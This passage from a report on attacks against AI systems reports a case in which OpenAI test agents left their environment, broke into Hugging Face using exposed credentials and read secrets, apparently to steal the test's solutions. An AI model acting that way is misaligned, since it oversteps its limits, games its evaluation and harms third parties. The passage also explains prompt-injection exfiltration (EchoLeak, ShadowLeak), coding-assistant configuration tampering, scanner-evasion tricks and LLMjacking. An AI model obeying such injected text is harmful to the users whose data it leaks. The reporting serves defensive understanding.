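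Tom's Hardware also reports an allegation that LiteLLM was vulnerable because of fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. This conflicts with Dholakia and Jaff's technical explanation that the attackers obtained the publishing token through Trivy. Their explanation accounts for the theft without Delve and is more convincing.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step, breached Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws when they left their test environment. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, which they expected to find on the company's servers.

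On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. The agents later combined these credentials with software flaws to run their own code on the company's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the flaws were in the system that automatically processes the datasets that users upload, and a malicious dataset made it run commands hidden in the data. From that first server, the agents collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

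The agents took few files compared with the number of systems they entered. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's investigation also found that the agents accessed an internal database, five customer datasets and one stored secret containing 136 keys. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

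The agents also gained write access to code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its software, and no evidence that anyone had altered the public models and datasets on its website. Many developers download those models and run them on their own machines, so altering the models could have spread the attack to those developers.

None of these accounts lists a customer's private model among the copied files, but that does not prove the agents copied none. Dubach makes a similar point about the internal database, where investigators found no bulk extraction in the logs they examined but could not rule out that some data left the company. A large theft of weights is still unlikely, because the agents were trying to pass the test, and a customer's private image generator, for example, would not have helped them. A criminal with the same access might have taken such models.

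The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios. They used exposed credentials on four outside services, where OpenAI found no sign of wider damage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face used a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. It cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face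 to revoke the credentials the agents had used and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse about 17,600 actions. It first tried commercial language models, but their safeguards rejected the logs for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials recorded in the logs from reaching another company.

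An early version of the investigation gave the campaign's duration as about two and a half days. Hugging Face later explained that the agents spent that long inside its own systems, and that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days. It also stopped describing the customer datasets as answer keys and instead said that they appeared to be connected to the test.

### A fake OpenAI model

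The poisoned LiteLLM releases carried malware under the genuine name of a package that developers already trusted, while a campaign in May 2026 relied on a copied name. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word.

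The page had instructions to download the repository and run a script to start the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), on a Windows computer the script fetched a second program, which requested administrator rights, set the antivirus software to ignore certain files and installed malware. The malware took screenshots and collected data from web browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, the chat service Discord and FileZilla, a program for moving files to and from servers. Browser data can include saved passwords and session cookies, so a developer who only wanted to try the model might have given a thief access to her employer's systems.

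Within 18 hours, the fake model had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads. The attackers may have inflated that count to make the page look trustworthy, so it is a poor estimate of the number of victims. The security company HiddenLayer investigated the model, and Hugging Face disabled access to it. Researchers found six more repositories with similar malicious code, some named after DeepSeek and Qwen models.

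This was phishing in the broad sense, because the attackers deceived people into running their program. They did not need to send emails or pick targets, since interested developers came to the page themselves. A careful developer could have noticed that the account did not belong to OpenAI. That check would not have helped against the poisoned LiteLLM releases, which appeared under the correct name on the correct website. The Hacker News does not identify any AI company that lost credentials or weights to the fake model.

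### Suppliers in place of phishing emails

Only the fake model is known to have depended on deceiving people.

| Case | First foothold | Known deception of a person | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Publishing token read by a poisoned scanner | No | FutureSearch's report to PyPI |
| Mercor, March | The LiteLLM compromise | No | The Lapsus$ listing and Mercor's confirmation |
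| Claude Mythos, April | A contractor's access and a guessed address, reportedly | No | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | A copied model page | Yes | HiddenLayer's investigation |
| Hugging Face, July | Exposed credentials and a malicious dataset | No | The company's own monitoring |

The Hugging Face case differs from the first three because the agents attacked the company directly. The exposed credentials resemble the tokens that Lasso Security found in public code in 2023.

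Attackers have good reason to go through suppliers. A phisher has to win the trust of someone at each company he wants to enter, while one stolen publishing token can deliver malware to every company that installs the package. Suppose the hospital's software depends on *m* packages, and each independently has a probability *r* of releasing a poisoned version in a given year. The chance of at least one poisoned release is

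1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ

For 200 packages and a probability of 0.1 per cent each, this is about 18 per cent. That is the same risk as 20 employees who each have a 1 per cent chance of falling for a phishing email. The hospital can train those employees and give them security keys, but it cannot do the same for the strangers who write most of the 200 packages.

A poisoned release harms the hospital only if its systems install it. Pinning reduces that risk because an attacker's new version does not replace the old one automatically. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages LiteLLM uses. Accounts differ on how long the poisoned LiteLLM releases were available, but by either account, a delay of even one day would have avoided them. But a delay also postpones security fixes, and it works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime.

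LiteLLM's makers are also replacing their permanent publishing passwords with short-lived tokens. The attackers have since found ways to use such tokens too, according to Google's report of 8 September, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). UNC6780's malware can take a token from a GitHub build server's memory while the server is using it, and the group can then publish a poisoned package that passes automated checks. To counter this, a company also has to keep untrusted programs, including its security scanner, away from the machine that publishes its software. Dholakia and Jaff describe this separation as part of LiteLLM's new design.

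### Whether anyone took weights

The documented losses in these cases were keys, source code and other data, along with access to a running model. No account of them establishes that anyone copied a model's weights. Google's September report, however, describes several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which thieves took companies' confidential AI material and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. Infosecurity Magazine lists the stolen material as "models, skills, prompts, source code and related research".

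"Models" in that list probably includes files of weights, since it appears separately from source code and prompts. But the magazine's summary does not mention weights, name the victims or describe how the thieves got in. The victims worked in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment in North America and Europe, so their models may have been small specialised systems, like the hospital's diagnostic model, rather than the most capable ones. The hospital model's 14-gigabyte weights file would be about a third of 1 per cent of the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor.

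## How often each kind of attack is recorded

Estimating how common an attack is requires a count of the attacks and a count of the systems that could have suffered one. No source provides both for AI systems. Surveys reach a known number of people but can count only what those people noticed. Collections of incidents depend on what victims, journalists and researchers chose to publish. Security companies investigate many break-ins but seldom publish totals. Comparing these sources still helps, because each is likely to miss different attacks.

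### What practitioners reported in 2022

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people, mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 24 (17.3 per cent) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems, and they could then describe what had happened in their own words. The researchers presented the result as the first published estimate of incidents that the media had not covered.

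| What they described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion (inputs that make a model give a wrong answer) | 3 |
| Poisoning (tampering with training data) | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another conventional attack | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Nobody described membership inference, model extraction or the theft of model weights. The conventional attacks included one that involved a botnet and one in which criminals used a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

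Even the five attacks specific to machine learning are doubtful. In two of the three evasion reports, autonomous vehicles misread images, and the respondents were not sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the more detailed of the two poisoning reports, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. The other respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.

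The vague answers matter more for inference attacks and stolen weights. Nine people gave no usable description, and some of the six who reported breaches wrote little more than "data privacy". Grosse and colleagues assumed that the breaches had nothing to do with machine learning but said they could not be sure. So 15 of the 24 answers could refer to almost any incident, including the copying of a model. The survey also counted people rather than incidents. Eight participants had each seen more than four circumventions, and the 24 had seen at least 70 in total, most of which they probably never described.

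The sample was not random. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people they approached declined because they knew too little about the subject, had not encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their field. This self-selection would tend to inflate the share who reported an incident. But 56 participants worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or still moving them into production, and an outsider cannot query a model not yet in service. Another 35 or so were academics without industry experience. If none of these academics was among the 24, the share among everyone else was about 23 per cent.

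A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the absence of membership inference could prove. Suppose a share *q* of all practitioners had seen such an attack. The chance that nobody in a random sample of 139 had seen one would be

(1 − *q*)¹³⁹

This falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 2.1 per cent. A random sample would therefore be reasonable evidence that at most about 2 per cent of practitioners had seen membership inference. But if only one victim in ten recognised the attack, the upper limit on the share whose systems had been attacked would rise to 21 per cent.

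Many participants might have failed to recognise an attack, since only 28.7 per cent said they knew about attacks on machine learning. If so, those who knew about such attacks should have reported more incidents than those who didn't, but Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that few attacks were missed, because the knowledgeable group had only 40 people and even they couldn't have recognised an attack that left no sign.

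### How many models an outsider can query

An attack may also be rare because few systems allow it. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders could access, and compared the answers with the access assumed in academic research on attacks.

Of the respondents, 37.3 per cent let people outside the company send their own inputs to the model and see the outputs, which is enough to attempt membership inference. Similarly, 35.3 per cent gave outsiders enough access to attempt model extraction. Only 6.6 per cent said that the public could access their training data, and 7.7 per cent had made the model itself public, which makes stealing it unnecessary. A quarter gave outsiders no access.

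The number of queries a system allows often rules out a particular attack. Of 40 papers on model extraction in a survey that Grosse and colleagues consulted, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12 per cent of Grosse and colleagues' respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed outsiders no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. A limit of 100 would stop most published extraction attacks but would do little against membership inference, which may need only one query per person.

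Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may partly explain why earlier surveys found few incidents. For membership inference, the effect cannot be very large. If only 37.3 per cent of systems were open to it, the 2.1 per cent limit calculated earlier would rise to 5.7 per cent of the exposed systems. However, the survey did not measure how much each model had memorised, and an attack on an exposed model that has memorised nothing will fail.

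Both surveys are now old. Grosse and colleagues did not send the 2023 questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it largely misses companies that build applications on rented models. These companies have no weights of their own to lose, but they do have prompts, connected documents and API keys. The survey is therefore a poor guide to application-level attacks, especially now that many more companies use such systems than in 2023.

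The 2023 paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues' *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* for a related mismatch. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attacks in practice do not currently need such sophisticated methods. If they are right, a search for incidents that resemble academic attacks will miss cruder ones, such as the job seekers who kept trying until something worked.

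### Real cases and researchers' demonstrations

Published lists of "real-world" attacks can mislead in the opposite direction, because many of the attackers were researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examined eight such cases, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue at the time.

| Case | What the attacker was after | Who carried it out |
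|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Getting malware past the detector | A third party that reported the flaw |
| Machine translation service | An imitation of the model | Academics |
| Facial recognition company | Training data and code on a badly configured server | A third party that reported the flaw |
| Printed patch on a hat | Avoiding facial recognition | Academics |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Getting spam past the filter | A third party that reported the flaw |
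| Chinese government tax office | Passing face checks with deepfakes | Criminals |
| Google search | Copying its results | Microsoft, according to Google |
| Voice recognition system | Passing as another speaker | Academics |

Only the tax office and search cases count as real attacks, if that means attacks carried out for the attacker's own gain and not to test or demonstrate a weakness. In the tax case, criminals used stolen photographs to impersonate people and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. In the search case, Microsoft denied copying Google's results in the way Google described, and the alleged copying needed no machine learning.

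Classified by the attacker's aim, five of the eight cases were attempts to fool a model, two were attempts to copy what a system does, and one was a server that anyone could read. None was membership inference or a theft of weights. Classifying by method instead would add a third case of model extraction, because the attackers in the spam-filter case first built an imitation of the filter and then used it to find emails that would get through.

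The share of researchers in the list does not measure their share among all attackers. Raff and colleagues excluded ATLAS cases that had no detailed account elsewhere or involved no automated method, and they added well-known papers on attacks claimed to be practical. Researchers also publish their successes, while criminals have good reason to keep a working method secret.

Raff and colleagues also rated how likely each kind of attack was, based on their own judgement rather than on counts. They considered model theft through an interface unrealistic, partly because the copy would always lag behind the original. American companies have since reported distillation campaigns that make this view look wrong, at least for the most capable models.

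### What Google has seen

More recent evidence comes mainly from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which publishes regular reports on attacks that use or target AI. In February 2026, it stated that during 2025 it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable ones) by the state-backed hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks. The statement does not cover criminals, private companies or groups that Google has not identified. In the same document, Google reported frequent distillation attempts by companies and researchers.

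Google could notice some kinds of attack more easily than others. It saw groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini to research targets and write code, so it was evidently monitoring their accounts. It would have been much less likely to learn of a break-in at another laboratory, unless the victim hired Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, or the thieves revealed themselves.

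The February summary also extends the finding to "generative AI products", so Google reported no direct attacks by state-backed groups on the applications in 2025 either. This is evidence that these groups mostly used AI as a tool, but not that they preferred attacking applications to attacking models.

In its report of 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described frontier models as "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said that attackers were increasingly targeting the software that connects them to other systems. The report drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini and Google's own research. Google sells such models and so has an interest in the first claim, but it gave specific examples of the second. In early February, attackers distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. The add-ons posed as useful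 skills but ran hidden commands. Mandiant also responded to "numerous" break-ins linked to TeamPCP's supply-chain campaign, which included the poisoning of LiteLLM. Google did not give a number, and because these break-ins were linked to one campaign, they are not evidence of many separate attacks.

An appendix to the May report matches the observed activity to techniques in MITRE ATLAS, which allows a rough count. Of the 12 techniques listed, 10 concern attackers who used AI or set up the accounts, tools and connections to use it. Another is jailbreaking, in which users write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The other, supply-chain compromise, is the only one that involves breaking into someone else's AI system. Neither membership inference nor model extraction appears, but Google had described extraction as frequent only three months earlier, so an attack's absence from one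 edition does not mean it had stopped.

In its September report, the source of the extortion cases described earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group also said that spies were increasingly targeting proprietary AI models and research in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A Chinese state-backed group, which Google calls UNC6508, targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This does not contradict the February statement, which concerned frontier models in 2025, but it means that statement should not be taken as evidence that state-backed groups are uninterested in stealing AI technology.

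One of the extortion victims was a healthcare organisation. Intruders took company data, drug research, AI research data and its own AI models, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026). The article does not mention weights, but a model the organisation trained itself would be of little use to a thief without them. In another case, attackers took source code, prompts, "model scripts" and secrets from a company that generates media with AI, but this is not evidence of stolen weights because scripts are code.

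ITmedia also reports that one distillation campaign against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts, spread over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. The campaign that Google described in February used about 100,000 prompts. Google says these attacks grew in scale during 2026, but each figure describes a single campaign that Google selected, so the roughly thousandfold difference between them doesn't measure the overall growth.

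Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes attacks by the North Korean group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group altered a settings file for the coding assistant Claude Code so that starting the assistant also downloaded a back door. This is an application-level attack by a state-backed group, although it targeted cryptocurrency businesses, not AI developers. Google also described a trade in LLMjacking, in which underground services resell unauthorised access to expensive models.

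### The sources compared

In the table, model extraction and distillation count as inference attacks, because the attacker learns about the model from its answers. "None reported" means the source describes no such case, though some may still have occurred.

| Source | Period | Population | Inference attacks | Theft of weights | Application-level attacks | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
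| Grosse and colleagues, first survey | Up to 2022 | 139 practitioners | None reported | None reported | 4 conventional attacks on surrounding systems | 15 of 24 answers too vague; depends on what people noticed |
| Grosse and colleagues, second survey | April to July 2023 | 271 practitioners | Possible for about a third | Unnecessary for 7.7%, whose models were public | Not measured | Measures access, not attacks; few users of rented models |
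| Raff and colleagues | Up to 2023 | 8 published cases | 2, one by academics | None reported | 1 exposed server | Selected cases; 5 others were attempts to fool a model |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | 2025 | Google's models and the groups it tracks | Frequent distillation | None by tracked state-backed groups | None by those groups on AI products | Unidentified groups; other companies' systems |
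| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May | Early 2026 | Mandiant's cases, Gemini and Google's research | None reported | None reported | Supply-chain attacks and malicious add-ons | No totals; victims who did not call Mandiant |
| ITmedia and Infosecurity Magazine on Google's September report | April to June 2026 | As in May, plus crime forums | Distillation, including one campaign of over 100 million prompts | At least 1 probable case | Supply-chain attacks and tampering with coding assistants | Unnamed victims; no totals |
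| Hindustan Times on Google's November report | Second half of 2026 | Google's and Mandiant's observations | None reported | None reported | LLMjacking and tampering with a coding assistant | A newspaper's selection from a longer report |

Whether inference attacks are rare depends heavily on whether the term includes distillation, for which Google alone has recorded more than 100 million hostile prompts. If the term covers only attacks on training data, the table contains no confirmed case outside research. The main exceptions, which are not in the table, are the copyright disputes, in which plaintiffs openly extracted text as evidence.

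The rows cannot be added together, because survey respondents, published cases and campaigns are different units, and the same incident may appear in several of Google's reports. The rows also cannot be used to calculate an annual rate, because Google does not say for how many AI systems it would have learned of an attack. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes the September edition as based on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Gemini, crime forums and other sources. Together, these are not a sample of any defined group of companies.

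### Attacks that nobody records

The attacks in these records tend to be easy to notice. A distillation campaign needs a huge number of prompts, and a provider can look for patterns among them. By contrast, an attacker who used the likelihood-ratio attack to test 1,000 people, with one query each, could spread the queries over ten accounts and finish in ten days. Each account would make ten queries a day, which would look like normal use by a doctor with a light workload.

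The theft of a weights file is easier to detect than an inference attack, but it can still go unnoticed. Copying the file leaves the original in place and the service running, so no customer complains. The only trace may be a log entry showing that an authorised account read the file. If a hospital deletes its access logs after 90 days and first suspects a break-in after six months, that entry will be gone. Extortion gangs announce what they took, so their thefts are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

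Application-level attacks often leave visible evidence. Anyone can examine a poisoned package on a public website, and the owner of a stolen API key eventually receives the bill. The recorded counts of the three kinds of attack could therefore differ greatly even if all three were equally common.

| Attack | Successful attacks | Share noticed | Share of those made public | Expected public records |
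|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Copying of weights | 100 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Use of a stolen API key | 100 | 80% | 25% | 20 |

Public records contain 100 times as many key thefts as membership inference attacks, but how common each really is remains unknown. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate on a scale of 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50, with the middle half between about 25 and 75, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. Perhaps the question was unclear, but practitioners may not know the answer.

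Companies can also keep quiet about the attacks they notice. Breach-notification laws generally concern personal data, so the hospital would normally have to report stolen patient files. A company that loses the weights of a model trained on factory measurements may have no such duty, and an announcement could alarm its customers and investors. The hospital's duty is less clear if a thief copies only its model's weights, which contain no readable records but might still reveal information about some patients. Anonymous surveys partly avoid this secrecy. Only one person is known to have refused to take part in the 2022 survey because of confidentiality.

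None of this shows that hidden attacks are common. Some would have visible consequences even if they left no trace in the victim's logs. A blackmailer who had used membership inference would have to contact the patient, and a thief who wanted to sell extracted records would have to advertise them. Google watches crime forums, and the press accounts of its September and November reports describe a trade in stolen access to AI services but none in records inferred from models. This is some evidence that criminals who want money rarely attack training data this way. It is much weaker evidence about an insurer who tests whether one applicant was a patient at the hospital, because the insurer could use the answer without telling anyone.

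## Why attackers mostly choose the application

Incomplete records may hide many attacks, but attackers also have practical reasons to prefer the application. A thief who wants money has to weigh what an attack requires against what he can do with the result.

### Costs and gains compared

An attacker's expected gain from one attempt is roughly

gain = *p* · *V* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success is worth to him, and *C* is the cost, including his time and the risk of arrest. *V* varies greatly between attackers. The hospital's weights could be worth a lot to a rival chain of clinics and nothing to a thief who wants free access to a chatbot.

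| Attack | What the attacker needs | Example of the cost | What he gets | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen API key | One working key | Almost nothing, if the key is in public code | Answers from an expensive model | Cancel the key |
| Prompt injection | A way to get text into the model's input | One email | Current documents, if the assistant can open them | Repair the application |
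| Training-data extraction | An account | $200 in fees for ChatGPT in 2023 | Memorised text, mostly public in that case | Block the method or retrain the model |
| Membership inference | The target's record and similar data | 26 hours of training for small image models | A probability that the record was in the data | Retrain the model |
| Distillation | Many accounts | Millions of queries | An imitation of the model | Close the accounts, but the imitation remains |
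| Copying the weights | Access to storage, and hardware to run the model | Unknown | The original model | Nothing that recovers the copy |

### Fresher and more specific data

The application can open current documents, whereas the model has memorised only part of its training data, which end at some date. If a doctor uploads a referral letter in the morning, a prompt injection might obtain its exact text that afternoon, even though the model's weights contain nothing about it.

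EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much data an assistant can expose. Copilot uses a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email containing instructions that Copilot would follow when it retrieved the message. Copilot could then include other company data in a web request that the attacker could observe, without the employee clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attack on customers. The subtitle of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate about the product but not about the attackers, who were researchers.

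A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the research agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak therefore show what an attacker could have gained, but they are not evidence that attackers choose this method.

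Criminals used prompt injection in 2026. In April, TeamPCP, the group that poisoned LiteLLM, began using a credential stealer called DUSTMAKER. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that DUSTMAKER tampers with the workspaces of AI coding assistants, which the group's earlier malware did not do. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes configuration files that push assistants into running the attackers' scripts. Some samples also contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attackers probably wanted AI security scanners to refuse to analyze the file and miss its malicious code. TeamPCP wanted working credentials, which a model's old training data would seldom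 contain.

Another attacker went after a company's documents more directly. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts the case, which Mandiant investigated. The attacker found a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake and used it to enter the company's Google Cloud account. He then searched its database tables for more credentials and set up his own retrieval-augmented generation system on the company's data. This gave him a tool much like the one the hospital's doctors use, and it could quote current files exactly.

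The application is a worse target than the model when the owner has already deleted the data, because the model can still reproduce text it memorised in training. A blackmailer looking for details of an illness someone had ten years ago might therefore learn more from the model.

### LLMjacking

Most people who steal access to a language model want it to write code, translate or answer questions, and do not need the weights for this. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says one motive he sees among buyers in underground markets is that "a lot of hacker crews just want LLM tools."

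The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. At first, thieves used only the models a victim had already switched on. By that summer, they were also activating models themselves, and the cost to a victim could exceed $100,000 a day, according to CyberInsider. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* describes how thieves later began selling access in underground markets and running attack tools on other people's models.

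Microsoft sued one group of resellers, a network it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said the network had gathered customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to enter the Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. Some users allegedly created fake intimate images of celebrities with it. A court order had already allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. The case probably disrupted this network, but the wider market kept growing.

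Attackers obtain keys in several ways. One group collected them from public GitHub code and tested each with a request too small to trigger the owner's alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Others use infostealers, programs that copy passwords, keys and session tokens from an infected computer. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how the identity company Okta analyzed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys. Some victims may have installed such malware while looking for an AI tool. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads steal corporate credentials and browser sessions.

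A stolen cloud credential can be valuable even if the victim does not use AI. In several cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers turned on AI services that had been off. Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, which summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an attack in May 2026. The attacker had a long-term access key, but the cloud service initially blocked access to its models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials with more permissions, completed the activation requirements and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service limited the request rate. The requests differed in length and went to several models in several regions, so CrowdStrike concluded that many probably came from the attacker's paying customers.

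Owners can cancel stolen keys, so attackers try to set up other ways in. Some created hidden administrator accounts, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around usage limits, while checking the victim's billing page to track the spending, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

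### The price of stolen access

Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. At that discount, a $200-a-month subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the account.

Other criminals run services that Google calls LLM Mixers, which combine many stolen keys behind one address and resell access to subscribers. A buyer may not notice when one key stops working. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. At almost $2 per call, about 30 similar calls would cost as much as a month's subscription, so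 the reseller makes money only because the victims pay for the calls.

Resellers can offer low prices by using free credits as well as stolen keys. Kirk describes resellers who register large numbers of false accounts to collect free trials and promotional credits. One of them, Poison Claude, reportedly used $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service and had nearly 900 active users. Google's researchers believe that Jet Night's prices are so low that it can be profitable only with stolen keys. The prices alone are weak evidence of theft, but the half-million calls through stolen keys are much stronger evidence.

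The trade appears to have grown during 2026. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but now saw a whole ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, in which they mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Criminals can sell access to a popular model immediately, whereas mining uses a victim's resources gradually.

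Companies can limit the damage with spending caps. Jet Night's victim lost an average of about $35 a second, so a $1,000 cap would have stopped the calls after about half a minute if the provider had enforced it immediately. But an attacker who controls the cloud account may be able to raise its limits. In the case ITmedia describes, the attacker applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors at the victim's expense. A cap works better if someone with the stolen credential cannot change it.

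### Open servers and Symantec's decoy

Some attackers do not need a credential because the owner has left a model server open to the internet. The hospital's developers might set up a test server without a password for one afternoon and forget to switch it off. A stranger who finds the server can use the model for free.

The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service, to find out who looks for such servers. It logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most senders were looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

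One sender, who believed the decoy was a real model, submitted the full instructions for an attack agent they were running. The agent was meant to use the stolen model to plan its attacks. Its instructions were to scan for targets, break into web applications, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. This is clear evidence that a real attacker was looking for exposed AI services, but weaker evidence of success, because the decoy did not run the commands.

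Other honeypots recorded similar activity. GreyNoise counted over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. Techzine reports that a campaign Pillar Security called Operation Bizarre Bazaar produced 35,000 sessions in December and January, or 972 a day. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes almost 3,000 attempts to exploit one flaw in LiteLLM, from just over 20 addresses. One automated scanner can send thousands of requests, so these totals do not show how many attackers there were, but they suggest that the hospital's forgotten test server would soon receive unwanted requests.

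### Why few criminals can use a stolen frontier model

A computer has to keep all one terabyte of a trillion-weight model in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. This is true even if the model uses only some of its weights for each word, because the next word may need different ones. A thief would need at least 42 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, or 13 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, plus more memory for the users' text.

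At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 13 processors would cost $325,000, not counting the servers, the fast connections between them or the electricity. The same sum would buy about 450 years of a Jet Night subscription. The thief would also have to adapt or write software to run the model across all the processors, and would not receive the owner's later improvements.

An attacker could rent the hardware to run stolen weights, or steal time on it. In April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense. Hardware is therefore less of an obstacle than its purchase price suggests. But someone who has taken over a company's cloud account can often switch on a commercial model there, which is much easier than stealing a terabyte of weights from another company.

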